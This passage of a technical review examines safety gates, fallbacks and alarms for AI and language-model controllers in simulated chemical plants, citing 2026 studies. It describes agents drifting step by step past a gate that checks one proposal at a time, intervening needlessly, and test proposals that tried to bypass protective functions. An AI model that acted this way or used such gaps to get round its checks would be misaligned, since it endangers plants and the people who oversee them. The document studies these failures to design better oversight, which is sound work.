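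When the aim was to make as much polymer as possible, the controller without the constraint severely broke both the quality limit and the safety limit in the first batch. Large violations continued in the following batches, even though the model now had examples of the actions that caused them. With the constraint, none of the 20 simulated first batches broke a limit, and violations over the early batches were 10 to 100 times smaller. Yield was much lower at first because the constrained controller stayed close to the conditions it had data for, but by about the seventh batch it produced nearly as much as a controller with a perfect model. Twenty runs are a small sample, though, and it would be unsurprising for all of them to be clean even if one batch in ten broke a limit.

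Tan and colleagues also had to weaken the constraint. With little data and a narrow temperature band, the margins can fill the whole band, so that no action satisfies the constraint and the controller has no output. They therefore soften selected constraints by adding a slack variable $s$:

$$\min\; \text{cost} + \alpha s \qquad \text{where} \quad s \ge \mu + z\sigma - b, \quad s \ge 0$$

The controller may now exceed the tightened limit by $s$, with a penalty of $\alpha$ per unit. Tan and colleagues state that this gives up the guarantee. In the example reactor, with a penalty of $100 per degree, the step to 86 °C would exceed the tightened limit by 1.5 °C, for a penalty of about $150. Since the step earns $200, the controller would take it despite the 4.4% chance of an alarm. A penalty of $1,000 per degree would prevent this step, but the controller would still exceed the limit by the same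 amount for a step that earned $2,000.

An optimiser that must return a move every 50 seconds can hardly avoid softening its constraints. A separate gate can keep them hard because it can reject a move, as long as something else can control the plant in the meantime.

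## What should happen when the gate refuses?

When the gate refuses a proposal, the plant runs on a fallback, which can also be wrong. In steady conditions this rarely matters, because the loop stays at the old setpoint and the plant loses only a little production. During an upset, holding that setpoint may lead to a trip.

Suppose a fault in the cooling-water supply stops the jacket from getting colder than 72 °C, even with the valve wide open. At 80 °C the reaction produces 1 unit of heat and the jacket removes 0.8. The tank warms, and heat production exceeds heat removal all the way to the trip at 100 °C. The AI, which here can also set the feed rate, proposes cutting the feed by 30%. If the heat falls in proportion, the reaction produces 0.7 units and the tank cools again. But the records contain nothing like this situation, so the uncertainty is high and a confidence gate refuses the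 change, causing a trip that the AI would have prevented.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar case, in which deposits gradually insulated a reactor from its cooling jacket. The control loop opened the cooling valve to its limit, but the temperature still rose past the safety threshold. Reducing the feed brought the temperature back down.

The cost rule in the previous section assumed that a refusal carries no risk. If keeping the old setpoint has its own chance $q$ of a trip, permission pays when

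$$p < \frac{G + qL}{G + L}$$

With the same gain $G$ of $200 and loss $L$ of $20,000, the threshold rises from 1% to 31% if $q$ is 30%. Relaxing the gate that far based on the formula would be reckless, because estimates of $p$ and $q$ are least reliable during an upset. A better use of the idea is to test both the proposal and the fallback by running the digital twin once with each. Engineers can also approve a few protective moves in advance, such as a feed cut, and let the gate pass them at lower confidence.

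### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Safe when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last accepted setpoint | The plant is steady and conditions are the same as when the gate accepted it | The feed, the cooling or the equipment has changed |
| Return to a known safe setpoint | The plant can still get there by a safe route | A valve sticks, or engineers verified the setpoint for a different feed |
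| Hand over to conventional control | The conditions are new to the AI but the equipment works | The valve is already at its limit, so another controller has nothing left to adjust |
| Call the operator | There is time to understand the problem and act | The fault is fast, or many calls arrive together |
| Shut down in order | Cooling and stirring will last until the end of the procedure | The fault develops faster than the procedure |

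Holding the last setpoint is the usual choice because it is simple, but it failed in the simulated plant described in the next section. A held setpoint should therefore expire, because after half an hour of refusals, the gate's approval of that setpoint is half an hour out of date.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives advice on shutdown that still holds up. Shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. An operator can do it manually if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Faults that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

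If the controller is a language model, the system can ask it for another proposal before trying any of these options. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, the software adds the reason for a rejection to the next prompt, and an engineered fallback takes over after a fixed number of attempts. The tutorial recommends precise reasons, such as which limit the plan would break and by how much, because the model then finds an acceptable plan sooner. But repeated attempts also give the gate more chances to pass a bad plan by mistake. If a gate wrongly passes 10% of bad proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five bad proposals is 41%.

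### How much time there is

Engineers call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

Suppose the example reactor loses all its cooling and then takes 20 minutes to warm from 80 to 90 °C. Heat output doubles every 10 °C, so each further 10 °C takes half as long as the one before. Suppose also that the vessel is in danger at 110 °C.

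| Minutes after the failure | Tank temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | Cooling stops |
| 20 | 90 °C | High alarm |
| 30 | 100 °C | Trip |
| 35 | 110 °C | Hazardous event, if nothing has acted |

The process safety time for this failure is 35 minutes. It would be much longer for the partial cooling fault described earlier, because that fault would take more than four hours just to reach the trip.

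The safety system has only the last five minutes in which to act. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) quotes the relevant clause of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems. The clause requires designers to specify how fast each safety instrumented function must respond to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. According to Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, the common rule of thumb is less than half of the process safety time, which seems to be a judgement about how cautious to be. In the example, half would be 17.5 minutes, but the tank reaches 110 °C only five minutes after the trip point. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a trade publication, avoids this problem by splitting the process safety time into the time to reach the trip point and the time left for the function to respond. The function actually has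 less than five minutes, because material already in the tank keeps reacting after the feed stops.

The AI, the gate and the operator must all act within the 30 minutes before the trip. If the AI reacts only to the alarm at minute 20, its next proposal may not be due for another five minutes. In the reactor simulations by Vyas and colleagues, producing and checking a plan took 43 to 52 seconds on average. Running the twin 299 times, as in the previous section, adds two and a half minutes. A refusal could then come after minute 28, leaving less than two minutes before the trip.

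That is too late for a person to respond. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, says an operator should be expected to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the reading turn round. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says operators should have enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation escalates. The operator should therefore learn of the problem when the alarm goes off, while the AI is still working on it.

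Starting earlier would be better still. The novelty detector that Vyas and Mercangöz tested confirmed a loss of condenser cooling after 1.5 minutes. If a detector were as fast here, a refusal would come by about minute 10 and leave the operator 20 minutes.

Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can claim that an alarm with a human response reduces risk by a factor of at most ten, however early the operator is called. To claim more, the company must treat the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system.

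### Changing controllers without a jolt

A change of controller can disturb the plant even when both controllers are sound. Suppose that the AI moves the cooling valve directly and a conventional loop stands by. Leaving out the term for how fast the error is changing, the loop sets the valve opening $u$ to

$$u = Ke + I$$

where $e$ is the temperature error, $K$ is the gain and $I$ is the contribution from accumulated error. The tank is at 82 °C, 2 °C above its setpoint, and the AI has the valve 55% open. The loop's gain is 3 percentage points per degree, and its $I$ has stayed at 40% since it last ran. If it takes over now, it will set the valve to 3 × 2 + 40, or 46%, and so reduce the cooling of a tank that is already too hot.

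The remedy, known as bumpless transfer, is to choose $I$ at the moment of the switch so that the output stays where it is:

$$I = u_{\text{now}} - Ke$$

This gives 55 − 6 = 49%. The valve stays at 55%, and the loop adjusts it from there. Similarly, an MPC fallback has to keep updating its estimate of the plant's state while the AI is controlling the plant, or it will start from an old estimate.

If the AI proposes only setpoints, the same loop runs throughout and the jump comes from the change in setpoint. Going from 84 back to 80 °C in one step would open the valve by 12 points at once. Lowering the setpoint by half a degree a minute is gentler and takes eight minutes. In an emergency, though, the plant may need a sudden jump to full cooling, so the software should allow it.

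Frequent switching is a separate problem. Suppose the AI loses control whenever its estimated uncertainty exceeds 2 °C and regains it as soon as the estimate falls below that limit. If the true uncertainty is about 2 °C and each estimate varies randomly by 0.2 °C, each check is about equally likely to give the AI control or deny it. With 12 checks an hour, control switches about six times an hour. Two controllers that each keep a plant stable on their own can make it oscillate if they alternate quickly.

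Separate thresholds for losing and regaining control prevent this. If the AI regains control only below 1.5 °C, it would do so by chance about once in 13 hours. Alarm management already uses separate thresholds. The IChemE Safety Centre guidance defines an alarm flood as starting above ten alarms in ten minutes and ending only when the rate drops below five. With separate thresholds, however, the AI sometimes stays out of use after it has become reliable again.

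### Too many refusals to announce

If a plant has 50 loops, each with an AI that makes a proposal every five minutes, the gates receive 14,400 proposals a day. If they refuse 5% and every refusal triggers an alert, the control room gets 720 alerts a day, or an average of five every ten minutes.

The usual references are EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, and ISA-18.2, the American standard. HPOG's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness* (2016), written for the oil and gas industry, lists the EEMUA benchmarks for alarm rates in steady running. Less than one alarm in ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The IChemE Safety Centre, which draws on both documents, sets a target of about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes and rates anything above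 two as poor. Five gate alarms in ten minutes would be well into the poor range, even without counting the plant's other alarms. To reach the target, the gates would have to refuse no more than 1% of proposals.

Such numbers have been ignored before, at a gas plant in Australia where explosions in 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day.

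The average also doesn't show how bad the worst periods would be. Even if refusals were independent, just over 1% of ten-minute periods would contain more than ten, while the target for time in flood is below 1%. In practice, refusals would cluster. If a new feedstock makes 20 of the 50 loops unfamiliar to the AI, the gates could issue 40 refusals in ten minutes, a rate classed as hard to cope with in the EEMUA benchmarks. The plant's ordinary alarms would probably be sounding at the same time.

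Most refusals should not be alarms. Slaugenhaupt explains in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that under ISA-18.2, a notification counts as an alarm only if the operator can do something about the problem. When the loop keeps running at 80 °C, the operator has nothing to do. The current edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, which suit a routine refusal better.

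If the gate raises an alarm only after refusing three proposals in a row on the same loop, and refusals are independent, operators would get about two alarms a day across the whole plant. When many loops fail together, one message naming the likely cause is more useful than 20 separate ones. The display should still show at all times which loops the AI controls. Bainbridge insists that automatic systems should fail obviously, and operators could miss the failure if a gate quietly holds old setpoints all day.

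### The operator gets the hardest cases

Fewer alarms also give operators less practice at handling refusals. Two calls a day across 50 loops is one call per loop every four weeks. If five crews share the shifts, each crew will deal with a refusal on the example reactor two or three times a year. Most of these refusals will be cases unlike anything in the AI's records.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with the hardest tasks and the least preparation for them. She describes studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level quickly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong, and the task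 calls for more skill than normal.

Operators also need time to learn the plant's present state. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the example, the trip comes only half an hour after cooling is lost. Operators can't solve this by watching more closely, because experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

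Asking the operator to judge the AI's proposals may not help either. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work. Operators may also distrust the automation. At one automated plant, they would switch to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. These results are old, and Bainbridge reports them without figures. As she describes them, none covers whether showing operators the automation's uncertainty helps, so a plant that wants to display "86 ± 2.35 °C" should first try it with its own operators in a simulator.

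Automation can also handle some of the upsets. Vyas and colleagues used two small OpenAI models to find new setpoints after faults in a simulated reactor. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The difference came mainly from runs with a cooling valve stuck almost shut, where GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten and GPT-4o-mini in four. A run counted as a failure if the conventional fallback had to take over, so a failure did not necessarily endanger the plant. Newer models might well do better. Some of these faults don't require a language model, because any control system can follow a rule such as "If the cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is still rising, cut the feed."

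The reply works for faults that somebody has foreseen. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a digital twin can check a plan only against faults that engineers have already modelled. As automation gets better at handling known faults, more of the faults left to operators are unknown ones, and operators get even less practice between them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, objects to treating people's variability as a defect to remove, because few of the usual safety measures would work without it. Operators rely on that variability when they improvise a response to a fault that nobody modelled.

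It also takes practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't possible. A plant with a consequence gate already has most of a simulator in its digital twin, and it can draw exercises from its log of refused proposals. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

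## Do gates keep simulated plants out of trouble?

Three studies from 2026 let language models supervise simulated plants and compared the results with and without checks. Their findings seem to conflict. Rosenthal found that a gate contained a serious failure, but most of the gate's refusals came from a badly placed limit. In one set of runs, Vyas and Mercangöz cut plant stops from nine to five with some checks, but they saw little effect in most of the other sets. Alhazmi removed every check and got the same result.

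### Three plants and their checks

Rosenthal's plant is a standard 40-stage distillation column that separates two liquids. The lighter one should make up 99% of the top product and 1% of the bottom product, and correcting one purity disturbs the other. The agent, a language model with public weights called DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sets purity targets, and MPC adjusts the column to meet them. Rosenthal compares this arrangement, with and without a gate, to MPC alone and PID alone.

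Vyas and Mercangöz tested four small or inexpensive language models on a simulated plant that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. They used 20 scenarios, ten with a single fault and ten with two or three at once. The faults include failed pumps, a leaking drum and a loss of condenser cooling.

Alhazmi used the Tennessee Eastman process, the benchmark on which a linear monitor missed small faults. Each of 13 scenarios was run three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 hours. In five scenarios the basic control loops are sufficient on their own, in five they let the reactor pressure rise until it causes a trip, and in three they can't deliver a requested change in product composition. The agent's options include switching on two sets of control loops that engineers designed for such cases and that basic control leaves off.

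| Plant | What the agent can change | Check on each proposal | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column | Two purity targets | 30-minute simulation against nine limits | The last accepted target stays |
| Acetone plant | Setpoints, feed rate, standby pumps, emergency cooling, gas release | None, a second language model, a 30-minute simulation, written rules, or rules plus simulation | Up to three more attempts, then usually no new action |
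| Tennessee Eastman process | Setpoints, extra control loops, approved procedures, shutdown | Limits on range, speed and number of moves, plus a six-hour simulation | One revised proposal |

### What the agents did without a gate

Rosenthal scores each run by its integrated absolute error,

$$\text{IAE} = \int \lvert y - y_{\text{spec}} \rvert \, dt$$

where $y$ is the measured value and $y_{\text{spec}}$ is the specification. A tank that is 2 °C off target for ten minutes would score 20 degree-minutes.

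The agent had two tasks, each at 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition. When the column started away from its specification and had to get there, the agent's 95th-percentile error was 58.6, against 162.1 for MPC. When the column started on specification and a change in the feed pushed it off, the agent's error was 3.90 and that of MPC was 0.38. So the agent was nearly three times better at reaching new targets and ten times worse at rejecting disturbances. (Rosenthal also quotes a factor of 16 for the loss, which is the upper end of the confidence interval.)

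The agent's win over MPC on the first task is less certain than its loss on disturbances. The MPC used a linear model with fixed weights, and Rosenthal did not test versions that adapt to the operating point. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs on the first task failed before the end, so its score may partly reflect which runs finished. With a second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, only 33 of 800 runs on that task finished, and Rosenthal does not count them as confirmation. The second model also lost to MPC on disturbances, by a factor of about 1.7.

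Rosenthal also put the agent above the PID loops with no MPC in between. At the normal operating point, this setup handled every disturbance worse than the same loops with fixed targets. After a 20% rise in the feed, for example, its median error was 1.02, compared with 0.33 for the loops alone.

Agents help more once something has broken. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios in the acetone plant ended in a plant stop. In the first set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and no checks, nine ended that way. On the Tennessee Eastman process, basic control kept the plant within its limits in 24 of 39 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 did so in all 39.

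A much simpler program, a fixed rule table, did as well as the language model on the main outcome. Alhazmi wrote it to cut production when pressure becomes critical, switch on the extra control loops when alarms persist, and adjust the relevant setpoint when a level alarm sounds. A conventional controller with the extra loops permanently on did equally well. As Alhazmi acknowledges, activating existing equipment could solve all the difficult scenarios. The language model was better at naming the cause, which it did in all 15 episodes where basic control tripped, while the rule table did so in two. The scoring was generous, since one correct diagnosis at any point in an episode was enough.

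### Checking a proposal against written rules

The rule checks in the acetone plant come from the ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) framework. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) set out the framework's tiers for grading advice offline. Vyas and Mercangöz, who also worked on that paper, turned the tiers into a gate that acts while the simulated plant runs.

With each proposal, the agent must submit a record of the action, the evidence behind it, the hazard it addresses and the checks the agent has made. Fixed rules then test the record. The last column applies these rules to the feed cut that the AI proposed for the example reactor after a cooling fault.

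| Tier | Question | A 30% feed cut in the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and consistent? | It names a real valve and a permitted size of move |
| T1 | Is the evidence genuine and current? | The plant's own log contains the temperature reading it cites |
| T2 | Does the record address the hazard? | It names the risk of thermal runaway |
| T3 | May this agent take this action now, by this procedure? | The AI has authority over the feed and has followed the required steps |
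| T4 | Are the predicted consequences acceptable? | The digital twin shows the tank cooling |

Tier T5 ranks the actions that pass, and T6 keeps an audit trail. A failure at any tier from T0 to T4 disqualifies the action, however well it does elsewhere. Only actions that pass all five get a score,

$$A = 0.15\,s_1 + 0.15\,s_2 + 0.20\,s_3 + 0.30\,s_4 + 0.20\,s_5$$

where each $s$ is the mark for one tier, from 0 to 1. If the formula applied to every action, one with a disastrous physical result and full marks on everything else would still score 0.70.

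ADMIT grades the action separately from the diagnosis. A model can correctly identify a loss of cooling and still propose an action that breaks a procedure or exceeds its authority. It can also fail to find the cause and ask a person for help, which ADMIT counts as valid when the plant's rules call for it. Misra and colleagues wrote both plant profiles released so far and report no results for any language model, so the evidence for the rules comes from the acetone plant.

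Vyas and Mercangöz first tested the gates on 20 proposals that they had designed to be inadmissible. The gates blocked 12. Four of these were attempts to bypass a protective function, six were requests for gas release or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. Tiers T0 to T3 don't predict physical effects, so a harmful action can pass them if it is properly documented.

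### What the checks changed

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the agent under two protocols. In the first, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the monitor detected a fault. In the second, the agent decided once when a fault appeared and again only after a new top-priority alarm or another pump failure. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| Model and protocol | No check | Second model as judge | Digital twin | Rules (T0–T3) | Rules and twin (T0–T4) |
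|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions after events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions after events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions after events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Checking helped most clearly when a drum leaked under the first protocol. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the control loop withdrew even more liquid. The plant stopped at minute 23, compared with minute 46 when no agent intervened. With the digital twin checking its actions, the agent instead cut the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which reduced the demand for liquid from the drum. The plant kept running until the leak ended.

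The twin helped choose among proposals as well as accept or reject them. Under the first protocol, it accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3% of decisions because it required a full recovery within 30 minutes. When no proposal met that requirement, the software used the best of the rejected ones if it was better than making no change. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from choosing among several proposals. A gate that held the old setpoints whenever it rejected a proposal might have done worse.

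Under the second protocol, the checks had less to prevent. Seven scenarios were hard for nearly every arrangement, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum. In the four cooling cases, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated each of the agent's main options in turn and found no single action that would keep the plant within limits. A model that handles the other 13 scenarios by itself will record about seven stops whatever the gate does. The agent also makes fewer decisions under this protocol, so it has fewer chances to do harm. But the two protocols also differ in their diagnosis and feedback, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

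Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, improved most, from 13 stops unchecked to seven with the rules. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, it did nothing when unchecked but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with the rules in place. A gate cannot start a pump by refusing commands, so filling in the record and reading the feedback probably pushed the model towards a usable one. The arrangement with rules also used a language model for planning, so the gate was not the only difference.

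Using a language model as a judge gave the worst results overall. The judge was a second call to the same model, with written criteria such as whether the action addressed the suspected fault and was in proportion to it. Stops rose from nine to 11 in one comparison and from 13 to 15 in another, stayed the same in two, and fell from seven to six in the last. The judge approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. The two calls may have made the same mistakes, like the models that picked the same wrong answers in the legal test. These results don't support relying on such a judge to protect a plant.

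All these differences are uncertain because each case ran only once. Suppose the twin cut stops from nine to five by preventing four and causing no new ones. If the twin had no effect and each of those four results were a coin toss, all four would still go the same way one time in eight.

The twin also had advantages a real one would lack, because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant, started from the true state, and already contained the fault. The agent had to work from a diagnosis instead, and the simpler of the two diagnostic methods ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test how a slightly inaccurate twin would change the results.

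They also paused the plant's clock while the agent and the checks were working. Mistral with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds per decision on local hardware. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant stopped after 414 seconds if nobody acted. The monitor takes about two minutes to confirm the fault, so Mistral's decision would come too late if the clock kept running. GPT-5 nano with the rules took 28 to 42 seconds, which would be fast enough.

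### Harmful sequences of acceptable steps

Every gate in these studies checks one proposal at a time. In Rosenthal's column, this let the agent move gradually away from the specification, because each of its early steps passed the gate.

The failure was most common at a high feed rate, when the feed rose by a further 20%. In six of ten runs without a gate, the agent treated the column's disturbed state as its new goal. The agent had been prompted to minimise the error, but the prompt didn't make clear that the error was measured from the original specification. As the bottom product became less pure, the agent relaxed its target to match, the MPC followed the relaxed target, and the product became even less pure. In one run, the lighter liquid reached 69% of the bottom product instead of 1%.

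For the early steps, the gate's simulation predicted that the column would stay well within all nine limits. But the simulation assumed that the proposed target would stay in place, and the agent relaxed it again five minutes later. The gate started blocking proposals only when one would have taken the bottom product past its 3% limit. By then, the last accepted target was already close to 3%, so holding it stopped the drift but kept the column far from its specification.

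The same thing could happen in the example reactor. Suppose the tank is 1 °C above its setpoint at every check after a change in the feed, and the AI uses the measured temperature as its next setpoint. The gate blocks any proposed setpoint if the twin forecasts a peak of 90 °C or more.

| Proposal | New setpoint | Forecast peak | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 °C | 82 °C | Permit |
| 2 | 82 °C | 83 °C | Permit |
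| 3 to 7 | 83 to 87 °C | 84 to 88 °C | Permit |
| 8 | 88 °C | 89 °C | Permit |
| 9 | 89 °C | 90 °C | Refuse, hold 88 °C |

After 40 minutes, the gate is holding the reactor at the hazardous setpoint of 88 °C. The gate would probably have blocked a direct jump from 80 to 88 °C if that had caused any overshoot.

In Rosenthal's runs, the gate still made the worst errors much smaller. The median error at this operating point fell from 6.40 to 0.49, and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77. None of the runs Rosenthal checked came back to within 0.001 of the specification within the hour. In an earlier round of tests, seven of the gate's 48 blocks stopped the agent's attempts to return, because the sudden change would have required a negative flow. This did not happen again in the main tests.

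Fixing the prompt worked better than adding a gate. Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, and the drift disappeared in all ten runs. With the new prompt and no gate, the median error was 0.13, about a quarter of the error with the old prompt and a gate. But engineers can only fix a prompt after they have found the fault in it, while a gate also limits failures that nobody has diagnosed yet.

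Alhazmi's agents failed in a similar way. Three of 156 episodes, run across four configurations of three language models, ended in a trip. Every action that led to those trips had either passed the checks or did not need to be refused.

- Claude Sonnet-5, on a setting that limits its reasoning, blamed a sticking valve for what was really a change in the raw material. It switched on the wrong protective loops and made repeated setpoint corrections until a vessel overfilled after 11.6 hours. On the higher setting, the same model named the right cause and kept the plant running.
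- GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself. Its changes upset the liquid levels, and a vessel ran too low after 16.5 hours.
- In another episode, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly and then changed its mind. The corrections it made for the second, wrong diagnosis overfilled a vessel.

Alhazmi's simulation projected six hours ahead, much further than Rosenthal's, but it ran without information about the true disturbance and could rate an action as safe that later contributed to a trip. Damage can also appear away from the original fault. When a hydrogen vent lost capacity in the acetone plant, the unchecked agent kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint. This eventually drained a drum at the column, and the plant stopped after the original fault had ended.

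Alhazmi suggests checking how the whole trajectory develops. One version that takes little computation is to limit the total change, as suggested earlier for small moves. If the AI in the example could not move the setpoint more than 4 °C from 80 °C without an operator's approval, the drift would stop at 84 °C. A more thorough version would let the agent control the twin for the next half hour, so that the simulation includes its later decisions. With a decision every five minutes, this takes about six extra calls to the language model. GPT-5 nano needed 21 seconds per unchecked decision under the first protocol, so at that speed the calls would add about two minutes. None of the three studies tried this.

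### A specification on the edge of a limit

Rosenthal's gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, or 32%. That rate overstates how dangerous the agent was, because 534 of the blocks came from the way the limits were set. The top product's specification and upper safety limit were both 99% purity. After many disturbances, the MPC settled 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above its target, so the simulated purity exceeded the limit even when the agent proposed exactly the specification.

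Of the 590 blocks, 221 changed nothing because the gate refused the specification and replaced it with the same specification. In another 318, the gate replaced a different target with the specification. In the remaining 51, there was no earlier accepted target to fall back on, so the run ended.

Fifty of those 51 came from one operating point with a low feed rate, where the agent behaved well. Every run there ended at the first proposal, before the planned disturbance began. A gate needs a default target for this situation, and engineers must approve that target before the agent starts.

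The 318 replacements helped. At the normal operating point, the median error after a drop in the feed was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. But the gate blocked 110 of 120 proposals in those runs, so the column was effectively running on MPC with a fixed target. The improvement shows that the agent's targets were making things worse, not that the gate could tell good proposals from bad ones.

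As a remedy, Rosenthal recommends setting the target further from the limit than the controller usually strays, but has not tested this. For this column, a target of 98.9% would leave a gap of 0.1 percentage points, more than the largest offset Rosenthal measured.

Rosenthal also reports that the gate detected 100% of violations, but warns that this is true by construction. The same simulation is used to decide whether to block a proposal and to define what counts as a violation. The early drift therefore doesn't count as a miss, although it did more harm than the purity offsets that caused most of the blocks.

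### Why the studies disagree

DeepSeek-V4-Flash made harmful proposals for Rosenthal's column, yet it kept Alhazmi's plant within limits in all 39 episodes. So model quality alone can't explain why a gate mattered in one study but not in the other.

Part of the explanation is how Alhazmi tested the checks. The test without checks used only Claude Sonnet-5 on its higher reasoning setting. With the checks on, this configuration had no trips, the simulation vetoed no proposals, and the fixed limits rejected only three, all at or barely beyond a limit. Removing the checks could hardly have changed this result. Testing GLM-5.2 without checks would have been more informative, because it had 27 rejections and two trips with them on, but Alhazmi did not run that test.

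Important protections also remained. The agent still had to choose from the same menu and could run the simulator itself before proposing anything. Even if the 39 episodes were independent, the absence of trips would be compatible with a true trip rate of up to 7%. Alhazmi concludes that the decisions were the model's own. The result supports that conclusion, but it is weak evidence that a plant could do without the checks.

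The value of a gate depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose that a share $b$ of proposals is bad, that the gate catches a share $c$ of those, and that it wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the good ones. During an upset, permitting a bad action and refusing a good one may both end in a trip. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the gate does more good than harm only when

$$b > \frac{f}{c + f}$$

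With $c$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, the gate prevents more trips than it causes only if the agent is wrong more than 5.3% of the time. In steady running, where a wrong refusal does little harm, the gate is worthwhile at much lower error rates.

The studies also define failure differently. Alhazmi's main outcome is whether the plant stays within its limits without shutting down. In one scenario, the agent did not act on a request to change the product's composition in any of the three runs and left it 13.6 percentage points off target, but the plant still counted as stabilised. The agent made the change after Alhazmi added the deviation to the model's input. The four configurations intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, and only one of those episodes ended in a trip. Rosenthal's measure would have penalised any such intervention that moved the product off specification.

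The results suggest that a gate is most useful when the agent can choose from a wide range of targets, acts often and has little need to act, and least useful when a good agent picks from a short list of tested measures. These conclusions come from comparing studies with different plants, prompts and outcomes, so they still need a test in which only one of those things changes.

### Little evidence about confidence

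None of these experiments shows what a confidence gate would do. Rosenthal's gate uses only the simulated column, and Alhazmi's uses fixed limits and a simulation. In the acetone plant, the judge returned a confidence figure with its verdict, but only the verdict affected the decision. Tier T3 includes a confidence requirement for each type of action, but Vyas and Mercangöz did not test it separately from the tier's other requirements, which cover authority, procedures and whether the action can be undone. Proposals usually failed at T3 because a step in a procedure was missing or misplaced.

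*ADMITBench* treats the question as open. Misra and colleagues want test reports to include calibration and show how risk changes as a model declines more of the uncertain cases. Their proposed future work includes testing "whether calibration predicts safe abstention under sensor uncertainty".

Confidence might help with some of these failures. Rosenthal's agent drifted in six of ten runs and held the specification in the other four. If ten answers to the first doubtful decision had split the same way, their agreement would have been 60%, and a gate that required 90% would have blocked that decision at the start of the drift, before the simulation showed a problem. With the clearer prompt, all ten runs were identical. GLM-5.2's change of diagnosis could have been a similar warning. This is speculation, because a split between whole runs does not prove that the answers to any single question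 would split.

A direct test would run the same agent, with the same faults and the same fallback, under four arrangements: no gate, a confidence gate, a consequence gate, and a gate that refuses at random as often as the confidence gate does. The random gate is needed because even indiscriminate refusal can help, as it did when Rosenthal's gate blocked 110 of 120 proposals. If the confidence gate does no better than the random one, its confidence estimate is no use for deciding which proposals to refuse. The test would also need more runs than any of these comparisons had. It would take nearly 90 independent runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in plant stops from 45% to 25% (from nine in 20 to five in 20).

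## What has been tried in working plants?

The fullest public account of a learned controller in a working chemical plant is about a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The AI comes from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems. All the performance figures for this column come from these companies.

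### Two valves at Yokkaichi

Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so the column separates them well only if its liquid level stays steady. Its heat comes from steam, which costs money, and from waste heat, which is free but harder to manage when rain or snow suddenly cools the equipment. Conventional loops and model predictive control ran much of the plant but could not balance a steady level against steam savings, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored.

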